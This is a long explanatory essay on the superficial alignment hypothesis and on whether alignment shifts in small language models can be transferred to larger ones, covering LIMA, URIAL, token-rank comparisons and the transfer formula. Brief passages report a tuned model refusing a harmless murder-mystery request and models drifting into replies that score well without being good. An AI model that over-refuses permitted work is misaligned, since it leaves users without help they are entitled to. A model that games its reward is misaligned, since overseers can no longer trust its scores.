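# Does the superficial alignment hypothesis justify transferring alignment from small language models to larger ones?

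## The hypothesis and the inference from small models to large ones

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a large language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and that the later training which turns it into an assistant mostly teaches it a manner of replying. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *LIMA*, where they trained a large model to be an assistant on only a thousand examples. Other researchers have since inferred that if alignment adds little more than a manner of replying, it might be possible to take the change it makes in a small model and apply it to a much larger one, without aligning the larger model directly. Whether the hypothesis is true and whether it supports this shortcut are separate questions.

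### Language models before and after alignment

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that the model predicts the next token from the ones before it and builds a reply by repeating this step. Each prediction is a probability distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. The software running the model then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the part of the reply already written. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn that product into a sum.

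A base model has only been pretrained. It continues text, so its response to a question is often not an answer. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) lists the usual results: the model repeats the question, makes up more questions, adds background, or answers in a form people find unhelpful.

Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining, and it produces the aligned model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to predict good replies to a set of prompts. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the text is much narrower. Next comes preference training, classically reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns from their choices to give any reply a score called a reward, and the language model is then trained to produce replies with high rewards.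 Direct preference optimization is a simpler method that skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. More recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. The work that founded the hypothesis in 2023 dealt with models that had only supervised fine-tuning or RLHF, so its evidence doesn't cover this last kind of training.

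The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For an aligned model and its base model at a given position in a reply, it is the average, over all possible tokens, of the logarithm of the aligned model's probability divided by the base model's, weighted by the aligned model's probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two models generally gives a different number. In preference training, developers subtract a penalty from the model's reward, proportional to its KL divergence from the model it started as. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, explain that the model barely changes if this penalty is too heavy, but if it is too light, the model drifts into replies that score well without being good and loses some of what it learned earlier.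 Lin and colleagues use the KL divergence to measure where in a reply alignment has changed the model.

### Three claims under one name

Zhou and colleagues define the hypothesis as the claim that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge and capabilities, while alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model has seen forum threads, encyclopaedia articles, advertisements, source code and much else, and can continue any of them. On this view, alignment selects the part of that range in which someone asks a question and someone helpful answers. Zhou and colleagues add the corollary that if alignment is largely about learning style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

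The definition leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" undefined, and at least three different claims travel under it:

- Alignment needs little data.
- Alignment changes few tokens.
- Alignment adds no new ability.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, fine-tuning a model on a few hundred replies in rhymed verse would use little data and teach it no new facts, but it would change a large share of the tokens in its replies.

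Training can change few tokens and still affect more than style. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a base model of 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) with versions of it after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On competition mathematics problems, the base and trained models' distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of token positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under another. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. Inserting a small fraction of the reinforcement-learned model's token choices into the base model's text progressively recovered the gain in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of base choices into the trained model's text lowered accuracy to the base level. A handful of tokens can therefore decide whether an answer is correct, so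 counting changed tokens is a poor way to find out how much the changes matter. The study does not refute the claim that training adds no new ability, since the reinforcement learning mostly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates in the base model.

The claim about ability can also be true without the claim about data, because a model may have an ability that takes a lot of further training to bring out reliably. Nathan Lambert takes roughly this position in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He defends the idea that post-training draws out what a base model already has, but still calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because post-training has grown far beyond matters of style. A textbook chapter on RLHF from the publisher Manning similarly describes preference training as mainly changing style, tone and format while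 also raising benchmark scores.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) think that much of the dispute comes from the lack of a definition for the hypothesis. Supporters point to how little data fine-tuning needs, how few parameters it needs to change, or prompts that make a base model behave as intended without any training. Critics take the hypothesis to predict that performance will level off after a little training, and point to tasks where it keeps rising. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose task complexity as a common measure. They define a task's complexity, at a chosen level of performance, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that level, including any data or weights the program contains. They then restate the hypothesis as the claim that many tasks that are complex without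 a pretrained model need only a short program when that program can use one.

Their measurements give the hypothesis qualified support. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt models to strong performance on some of the tasks. But reaching the best performance with a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut the length needed for the same performance by several orders of magnitude. It is unclear whether a program of several gigabytes brings out an ability the model already has or contains the ability itself. This measure treats the difference as a matter of degree, which may be the fairest approach.

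### The alignment shift and the transfer formula

Transferring the effect of alignment from one model to another requires expressing that effect separately from the model. The usual choice is the alignment shift, which is the log-probability that an aligned model gives a token minus the log-probability that its base model gives the same token in the same context. A positive shift means alignment made the token more likely. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) call this difference the "behavior delta" in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*.

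Cross-scale transfer adds the small model's shift to the log-probabilities of a large base model. Written with plain probabilities, the addition becomes a multiplication:

transferred probability = large base probability × (small aligned probability ÷ small base probability) ÷ Z

Here Z is the sum of the products over all tokens in the vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Several versions also raise the ratio in brackets to a power that sets the strength of the shift. A power of 0 leaves the large base model unchanged, and a power of 1 gives the formula above.

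This example, with invented numbers, is adapted from a figure by Mitchell and colleagues. Suppose a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and the next token can only be "Paris", "Beijing" or "1955". The correct answer is Paris, and 1955 is the year he was born.

| Token | Small base | Small aligned | Aligned ÷ base | Large base | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
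| Beijing | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The small base model puts half its probability on a year, which does not answer the question, and splits the rest evenly between the two cities. Alignment makes the small model favour a place as the answer to "where", but it still gives Paris and Beijing equal probability. The large base model strongly favours Paris over Beijing, but it also puts half its probability on the year. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratios gives 0.81 for Paris, 0.09 for Beijing and 0.10 for the year. These add up to 1, so Z is 1. The result combines the small pair's shift towards answering with a place and the large model's preference for the right place. At this position the small aligned model's KL divergence from its base is about 0.37, in natural logarithms, all of it from moving probability from the year to the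 cities.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024), which applies the shift to logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities), points out that the terms of the same formula can be regrouped. The calculation then starts from the small aligned model's probabilities and multiplies them by the ratio of the large base model's probabilities to the small base model's. In the example that ratio is 1.8 for Paris, 0.2 for Beijing and 1 for 1955, and the answer is again 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10. Read this way, the formula takes a small assistant and corrects its facts with whatever a larger pretraining run has added. Both readings describe the same calculation, so a good result may be due as much to the large model's knowledge as to any portability of alignment.

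Mitchell and colleagues also justify this particular formula, starting from the KL penalty in preference training. If r is the reward of a whole reply and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability before training times exp(r/β). Conversely, for any model before and after fine-tuning, β times the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one is a reward for which the trained model is exactly optimal. This holds even if the model never went through reinforcement learning. The alignment shift of a whole reply is therefore an implicit reward, a score of how much alignment training favours that reply. Using the small model's implicit reward in the same equation, with the large base model as the starting point, gives the transfer formula.

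The formula therefore describes a large base model optimised for the small model's implicit reward, under a KL penalty of the same strength. In practice this holds only approximately. Computing Z for whole replies would require a sum over every possible reply, so Mitchell and colleagues renormalise one token at a time instead, as in the table. The derivation does not show that aligning the large model directly, on the same data and by the same method, would instil the same reward.

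### Four steps from the hypothesis to transfer

That gap is where the argument from superficial alignment has to do its work. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, draw the inference openly, though with a hedge. They take the superficial part of alignment to be essentially a restyling of tokens, remark that the pattern "may be universal across models", and on that basis try to move it from a smaller model to a larger one. Spelled out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

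1. Alignment mostly selects a style of reply that the base model could already produce.
2. The selection shows up as changes to a few tokens, most of them stylistic.
3. Aligning the large model would make the same changes.
4. The small model's alignment shift can therefore stand in for aligning the large model.

The evidence people usually cite for the hypothesis bears on steps 1 and 2. Zhou and colleagues showed that a small dataset can produce a good assistant, which Lin and colleagues fairly describe as indirect support. Lin and colleagues then compared base and aligned models token by token for more direct evidence. These experiments compare an aligned model with its base version or with other assistants. They do not test step 3, which asserts that alignment makes the same changes in two models of different sizes. Alignment could be purely stylistic in models of both 7 billion and 70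 billion parameters and still alter different tokens by different amounts, because the two base models start with different token probabilities. The example above assumed for convenience that the large and small base models gave the year exactly the same probability.

The claim that alignment needs little data gives even less support for transferring alignment from a small model. If a thousand examples are enough, they are enough for the large model too, so there is less reason to go through a small one. Liu and colleagues give the remaining reasons, which are that tuning very large models takes a lot of computing power and that some companies keep their models' weights private.

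Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose in *RAST*, as a separate hypothesis, that the changes reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning makes to output probabilities are "largely model-size invariant". In a preliminary study, they fed solutions from a model trained this way to base models, one token at a time, and found that the base model's first choice matched the next token more than 95% of the time at each of three sizes. This is good evidence that the changes are few, but weaker evidence that they are the same across sizes, since two models can each depart from their base at one token in twenty but in different places or directions. Testing the third step requires comparing the shifts themselves across sizes, or applying the small model's shift to a large base model and comparing the result with a directly aligned large model.

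## Aligning a base model with a thousand examples or a fixed prompt

If alignment mostly selects a style of reply that a base model can already produce, it should require little training or prompting. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on only 1,000 examples. The same year, Lin and colleagues placed a fixed prompt with three sample answers before every question, without changing any weights. Judges rated the resulting assistants close to models with far more alignment training, and in a few comparisons above them. Other researchers have since questioned what those ratings measured and whether the results hold on other tests and newer models.

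### LIMA's thousand examples

LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") started as LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues gave it supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with replies, about 750,000 tokens in total, and no preference training. Of the examples, 750 came from websites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

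Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts and uniform replies. From Stack Exchange they kept only high-scoring answers, and they filtered out any that were very short, very long or in the first person. In many of the replies they wrote themselves, they acknowledged the question before answering it. Although the dataset was small, they name the mental effort of making such examples as the main limitation of the method. They also had to decide by hand when to stop training, using 50 prompts they had set aside, because the model's predictions of held-out text got worse while its replies got better.

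In the main test, LIMA and the April 2023 versions of five other assistants each answered 300 new prompts once. Crowd workers compared LIMA's reply with one other assistant's at a time and either chose the better one or marked neither as significantly better. They judged LIMA's reply equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The results were similar when GPT-4 was the judge, and it chose LIMA's reply over its own 19% of the time.

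The remaining model, Alpaca 65B, is the same LLaMA base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-generated examples. Crowd workers preferred LIMA to it by a clear margin. This is the most informative of the five comparisons because only here do both assistants share a base model. The other four models differ from LIMA in both pretraining and alignment, so LIMA may lose to GPT-4 because its base model is weaker, which would fit the hypothesis well, or because it has had less alignment training, which would not. The experiment lacks a version of LLaMA 65B with full preference training to compare with LIMA.

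Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's replies themselves. Of these, 88% met the requirements of the prompt and 50% were excellent. Most of the prompts resembled something in the training data, so they also graded replies to 20 prompts of kinds that the data did not cover, such as a request for a stand-up routine. Of those replies, 80% met the requirements and 45% were excellent. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model learned a general way of answering rather than a set of templates.

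### Variety, quality and quantity of examples

To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on several alternative datasets. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the replies from 1 to 6.

- **Variety.** They compared 2,000 filtered examples from Stack Exchange, where the questions are of many kinds, with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. The two sites differ in other ways too, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.
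- **Quality.** A model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples without the filters scored about half a point lower than one trained on 2,000 filtered examples.
- **Quantity.** They repeatedly doubled the filtered Stack Exchange data, up to 16 times the starting amount, and scores did not improve.

People usually quote the last result, but it covers only one data source, one model size and one measure, helpfulness as rated by ChatGPT. One would expect a plateau on that measure if the model had finished learning how to present an answer. More data might still have improved something the measure barely captures, such as skill at mathematics.

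The effect of a small amount of data was more striking in conversation. None of LIMA's 1,000 examples contained more than one exchange. In ten live conversations, the model often referred back sensibly to earlier messages, but in six of them it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 sample dialogues to the data and fine-tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model conversation from scratch, so the base model probably learned it from the many conversations in its pretraining data and needed only a prompt to use that ability.

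In a footnote to the experiments, Zhou and colleagues report that 1,000 examples could tune the 7B model, but that training was more stable with at least 2,000. They give no figures, and stability depends on training settings as well as on size. Still, the same data appear to have had a less dependable effect on a model about a ninth the size of LIMA. This difference matters more for transferring alignment between model sizes than for LIMA itself.

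### URIAL's fixed prompt

Lin and colleagues went further and asked whether a base model needs any training to act as an assistant. Their method, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), leaves the weights unchanged and relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. The model continues the document it is given, so if that document consists of questions followed by helpful answers, the most likely continuation of a new question is another helpful answer.

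URIAL's document opens with a system prompt that describes in general terms how the assistant should behave. Three questions with example answers follow. They ask about common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. This text is 1,011 tokens long and never changes, and the user's question is added after it.

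"Restyled" refers to the sample answers, which Lin and colleagues rewrote in the style of ChatGPT because they noticed that people often disliked plainly written answers even when they contained no mistakes. The answer about energy opens with a greeting, gives a numbered list of topics, each with an explanation, and ends with a short summary and an offer of further help. In the answer about torture, the assistant declines, offers some sympathy and suggests going to the authorities.

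To score the results, Lin and colleagues put together 1,000 instructions from existing datasets. GPT-4 judged the replies to 800 ordinary instructions on five criteria:

- helpfulness: how well the reply deals with the request
- clarity: whether it is coherent and well structured
- factuality: whether its information is accurate
- depth: how thorough and detailed it is
- engagement: whether it has a natural, human-like tone

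The other 200 instructions asked for harmful content or tried to provoke it, and ChatGPT judged the replies on a sixth criterion, safety. The table shows the averages over all six criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. "Question only" means the base model received the question in a simple template, without examples.

| Base model | Question only | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
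| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The tuned versions are the developers' own assistants. The Llama 2 assistants had RLHF, while Mistral's had only supervised fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B, the URIAL prompt recovered about nine tenths of the difference between the untuned and tuned scores. With the prompt, base Mistral and Llama-2-70B scored higher than their tuned versions. Human annotators compared responses to 100 instructions and called 71% of the Mistral comparisons and 75% of the Llama-2-70B comparisons ties. In the rest, they favoured URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model.

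Much of the gain comes from the style of the examples. Three ordinary examples raised Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.18, and retrieving three similar examples for each question from a pool of 800,000 raised it to 3.72. Three fixed examples in the right style did better than either. Replacing them with three others in the same style left Mistral's score almost unchanged, at 4.64. A model can't learn facts about medicine or history from an example answer about wind turbines, so whatever it got right on those subjects came from pretraining. This is good evidence for the part of the hypothesis that concerns knowledge.

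Lin and colleagues also describe cases in which tuning seems to have done harm. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral's tuned model said no, while the base model with URIAL's prompt correctly gave the new name, Meta. The tuned Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, apparently because the request mentioned murder, but the prompted base model suggested ten. But Lin and colleagues say tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps).

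The criteria also somewhat favor URIAL. Its system prompt specifies well-structured, detailed and engaging answers, which nearly repeats the judge's definitions of clarity, depth and engagement. Those three criteria make up half of the average score.

### Whether judges reward style over substance

The results of LIMA and URIAL both depend on judges who compare or score whole replies. A forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, criticises the LIMA experiment for this, among other things. It objects that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks and that their headline figures count ties in LIMA's favour. The post gives the full breakdown and estimates how the judges would have split if ties had not been allowed, assuming that a judge's preferences follow a bell curve and that ties fall near the middle.

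| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA's estimated share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

Seen this way, LIMA still beats Alpaca and narrowly beats DaVinci003, but it clearly loses to the best assistants of its time. That is a less impressive result than "equal or preferred in 43% of cases" suggests.

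Readers of the post defended parts of the experiment. One thought human judgement was generally better than benchmarks, since test questions may have leaked into the training data and many benchmarks have faulty items. The same reader noted that GPT-4 was the best model available, so competing with it was a hard test. Another replied that MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that the post recommends, measures abilities that alignment training rarely improves. This is a good objection, because if alignment doesn't change what a model knows, a knowledge test of LIMA would mainly have measured LLaMA's knowledge. But comparing such scores before and after heavier alignment training would have tested the claim about ability directly, and the LIMA experiments don't do that.

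The post's criticism on safety is harder to answer. Its author argues that RLHF exists largely to make harmful or false replies rare, and that an assistant that is slightly better on average but abusive one time in ten is a worse assistant. LIMA's data included only 13 examples of how to handle a harmful request. Zhou and colleagues tried 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of the replies safe, but only 6 out of 10 where the user had malicious intent. They did not assess the safety of other assistants' replies to these prompts, so these figures have no baseline. A commenter objected that the hypothesis never promised to eliminate bad replies. The post's author answered that Zhou and colleagues claim a small dataset can tune a model "sufficiently", so the disagreement depends on how much is sufficient. Four safe replies in five may be enough to support a claim about style, but that rate is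 clearly too low for a method of making models safe.

The best evidence that judges can mistake style for substance comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Tests of specific abilities were less favorable. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, a 7B model's score fell from 17 before training to 10 after, and a 13B model's fell from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31.

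Measurements of style explain the difference. Before imitation training, the LLaMA model produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, about as often as a second reply from ChatGPT would. Nearly all the imitators' replies had an authoritative tone. In one example, an imitator answered a machine learning question with an overview, list and summary like ChatGPT's, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise missed such errors, and GPT-4 as a judge showed much the same pattern.

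This weakens both LIMA and URIAL as measurements. URIAL's evaluation does include factuality, and human annotators agreed with the automatic judgements in 87.8% of paired comparisons. But this agreement is weak reassurance when both kinds of judge miss the same errors. A fixed prompt in ChatGPT's style may earn some of its score the same way the imitators did.

The imitation experiment does, however, support the hypothesis itself. Training on a stronger model's replies transferred its style but almost none of its knowledge, while using a larger base model steadily improved accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning trains the model to extract what it already has. They add that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the style of the other's assistant. In a partial exception, training on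 6,000 short questions and answers made in the style of Natural Questions raised the 7B model's score on that test to 22 and the 13B model's to 27. The models may have learned some facts from this training, or they may have learned to give the short answers that the test rewards, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### The fixed prompt on another benchmark and newer models

Lin and colleagues tested their prompt on three base models, using their own dataset. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested it on more base models with MT-Bench, an established benchmark. In MT-Bench, the model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows some of the results.

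| Base model | First answer, URIAL prompt | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL prompt | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
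| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt scored higher than tuning on the first answer for only two models, Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B. Lin and colleagues had also reported that the prompt did better on the same two. It scored lower on every other model, usually by more than a point, and it scored lower on the follow-up question for all models.

With the same prompt, the base Llama-3-70B scored 7.71 on first answers, barely above the 7.61 of the base Llama-2-70B. The tuned version improved from 7.37 to 8.96. Post-training may have grown to include more than a change of manner, so that by 2024 a prompt could no longer replace it. Or the newer base models may have been able to do much more than this particular prompt brought out.

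Further tests by Zhao and colleagues give some support to the second explanation. They searched for the examples that most raised the MT-Bench score when added to URIAL's three. One more example raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61, and three more raised it to 7.81, closing about two thirds of the gap to the tuned model's 8.27. Choosing examples by their effect on the benchmark inflates the result, but the longer prompts also helped this model on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. Adding random examples of good quality helped only until there were somewhere between 10 and 30 of them.

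The follow-up scores are weak partly because all three of URIAL's examples end after one answer, so the base model had no sample of a longer conversation to continue. When Zhao and colleagues added a second question and answer to each example, the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned model's 7.73.

Some of URIAL's apparent success comes from its decoding method. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated words. With similar settings, Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL's prompt. Base models did much worse with random sampling, which sometimes picked one of the many unlikely and unsuitable tokens. Tuned models did well with either method. One effect of alignment is therefore to concentrate probability on good continuations, and greedy decoding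 achieves some of the same effect without alignment.

Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on identical data, taking examples from a high-quality instruction dataset and either putting them in the prompt or fine-tuning the base model on them. For first answers from Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods were almost equal with up to 50 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. Every example contained a single exchange, yet more examples made the fine-tuned models better at follow-up questions and the prompted models worse. Fine-tuning must therefore have taught the models something more general than the pattern in the examples. The results support LIMA's case, since a few thousand examples brought the fine-tuned Mistral model close to its official tuned version, but they count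 against treating prompting and fine-tuning as two ways of making the same change.

Zhao and colleagues also altered the examples to see which parts mattered. Removing the questions and leaving only the answers made almost no difference to URIAL. Pairing each question with an answer to a different kind of question lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 3.73. When the wrong answer came from the same category, so that its style still suited the question, the model scored 6.26. Style mattered most, as the hypothesis would suggest, but correct content also helped.

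The task-complexity measurements of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, which covered instruction following, are consistent with this view. Programs of a few kilobytes could adapt models to strong performance, and URIAL's prompt is a similar size, at roughly 4 kilobytes of plain text. The MT-Bench results also suggest that a short prompt provides most of the improvement over a base model and that the rest takes substantial resources.

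### Recovering an aligned model's replies from its base

A prompted base model could score well while giving quite different answers from its aligned version. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) examined the answers themselves. They asked Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B open-ended questions, some on disputed subjects and some seeking advice.

Base models are known to give very different answers when asked the same question five times, while aligned models give much the same answer each time. Lake and colleagues examined whether this means that alignment suppresses information, and found little sign that it does. On the disputed questions, the base model's replies averaged 37 words and mostly took one side, whereas the aligned model's averaged 412 words and usually presented both. A single aligned reply covered most of the useful points scattered over several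 base replies, and what it left out was mostly unhelpful. Choosing and combining points affects what the reader learns, so alignment changed more than tone, but the points were already in the base model's answers.

Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model reproduce the aligned model's replies by prompting alone. They measured the overlap in word stems between two replies, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Two replies from the aligned Llama model to the same question scored 0.34 on average for the advice questions and 0.36 for the disputed ones, so a base model with those scores would match the aligned model about as closely as the aligned model matches itself. With the best prompt, the base model's replies scored 0.33 and 0.31 against the aligned model's. Lake and colleagues take this as further support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, reasoning that a model has an ability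 if a prompt can consistently evoke it.

The principle is reasonable, but the best prompt included a summary, written by GPT-4, of the aligned model's answer to the question. The prompt therefore supplied the content of the reply, and choosing that content is a large part of answering an open-ended question. Lake and colleagues also drew five replies from the base model and counted the closest one, while the figure for the aligned model was an average over pairs. Prompts without the summary did worse, although replacing URIAL's human-written answers with the aligned model's own answers to the same sample questions did bring the replies noticeably closer.

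With URIAL's standard prompt, the base model's answers to these questions were still clearly worse than the aligned model's. On the disputed ones, GPT-4 scored the prompted Llama-2-7B 4.00 for helpfulness and 3.18 for depth, against 4.78 and 4.48 for the aligned model. Aligned replies thus appear to be among those the base model can produce, as the hypothesis claims. They are harder to find without first seeing the aligned model's answer, and Lake and colleagues caution that models above 7 billion parameters may behave differently.

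### From a shared prompt to a shared shift

URIAL's fixed prompt turned base models of 7 and 70 billion parameters into reasonable assistants and raised their average scores by almost the same amount, 1.43 and 1.41 points. Something about alignment therefore carries over from one size to another, which seems at first to be what cross-scale transfer needs.

Only the prompt carries over from one model to another. Each model uses its own weights to compute the prompt's version of the alignment shift, which is a token's log-probability with the prompt minus its log-probability without it. URIAL's scores show that each model's shift works for that model. Cross-scale transfer requires the small model's shift to work for the large model, which the URIAL experiment did not test.

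A prompt can work properly for two models even when the shift it causes in one would be wrong for the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model has learned the answer to a question and a small one has not. With no prompt, the small model starts to answer anyway with probability 0.90 and responds "I don't know" with probability 0.10. A prompt that calls for honesty changes these to 0.40 and 0.60, which multiplies the first by 0.44 and the second by 6. The same prompt moves the large model from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.97 and 0.03, because the honest response for a model that has learned the answer is to give it. Applying the small model's multipliers to the large model instead, and rescaling, gives 0.58 and 0.42, so the large model would respond "I don't know" 42% of the time to a question it can answer.

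The URIAL scores show some signs that models of different sizes respond differently to the same text. Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 for safety with one example and 4.96 with three. Llama-2-7B scored 4.29 with three examples and needed eight to reach 4.97, while its scores on the other criteria fell. In LIMA's footnote about the 7B model, the smaller model also seemed to need more examples. These differences are modest, come from a few models, and concern how much a given text aligns a model rather than which tokens change. They are still a reason to think that size may matter.

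Transfer also has to meet a higher standard because small datasets and fixed prompts work well. URIAL needs no small aligned model and no training, and Lin and colleagues recommend it for base models too large to tune easily, the same situation cross-scale transfer is meant for. Comparing a transferred model only with the bare large base model would overstate the small model's contribution. The fairer comparison is with the same large base model under a good fixed prompt.

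## Comparing base and aligned models token by token

Comparing base and aligned models one token at a time shows where in a reply alignment makes a difference, which scores for whole replies do not. Lin and colleagues, who also tested a fixed prompt, made this comparison and counted the positions where the two models would choose different tokens. People often cite these counts as direct evidence for the second step in the argument for transfer, that alignment changes only a few tokens, most of them stylistic. Since 2025, other researchers have made similar comparisons for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. Some also swapped tokens between the base and trained models to see how much the changes matter.

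### How to find a token's base rank

The procedure has three steps:

1. The aligned model replies to a prompt by greedy decoding, so every token in the reply is its first choice.
2. At each position, the base model receives the prompt and all the earlier tokens of that reply, and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The researchers sort the base model's tokens from most to least probable and find the aligned model's token in the list. Its place there is its base rank.

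A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, meaning both models rank the same token first. It is marginal if the base rank is 2 or 3, since the base model might still produce that token when sampling at random. It is shifted if the base rank is greater than 3.

Lin and colleagues applied this comparison to Llama-2-7B and its chat version on 1,000 prompts. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. They also compared base Llama-2-7B with Vicuna, which other developers built from it using only supervised fine-tuning, and base Mistral-7B with its official assistant. They report that 5 to 7% of positions shifted across the three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% calculated from the Llama averages.

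The words that shifted most often were much the same in all three pairs. Many open a reply politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great") or introduce a list ("Here", "including", "1"). Others belong to refusals and warnings ("sorry", "cannot", "However"), and "Rem" is usually the start of "Remember" in a closing reminder. Words that carry the facts were mostly unshifted. In one example, the aligned model answered "Chihuahua", and the base model also ranked that word first, as it did most of the words describing the dog's weight and length. The base model could complete the answer fluently when given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

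The two models' predictions also became more similar as the reply went on. The KL divergence between them fell, and the base model gave the aligned model's token a higher probability, in places almost 1. Soon after the fifth token, the average base rank was better than 5.

Like URIAL's scores, the counts are good evidence that the knowledge comes from pretraining, since a polite opening contains no information about which dog is the right answer. They are much weaker evidence about how much alignment changes a model's behaviour.

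### What the counts leave out

When the base model would have chosen a different token from the aligned model, the procedure continues from the aligned model's token. The figure of 77.7% therefore measures how often the base model agrees with the aligned model's reply, not how similar the replies would be if each model wrote its own.

Suppose the models agreed with probability 0.777 at every position, independently of the other positions. The base model, decoding greedily on its own, would then have a 0.777²⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 10²², of writing the same 200 tokens as the aligned model. On average, it would match between three and four tokens before first departing. Real disagreements are not independent and are more common near the start of a reply, so the true chance for a given reply may be far higher. But even with independent 95% agreement at every position, the chance would be only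 about 1 in 28,500.

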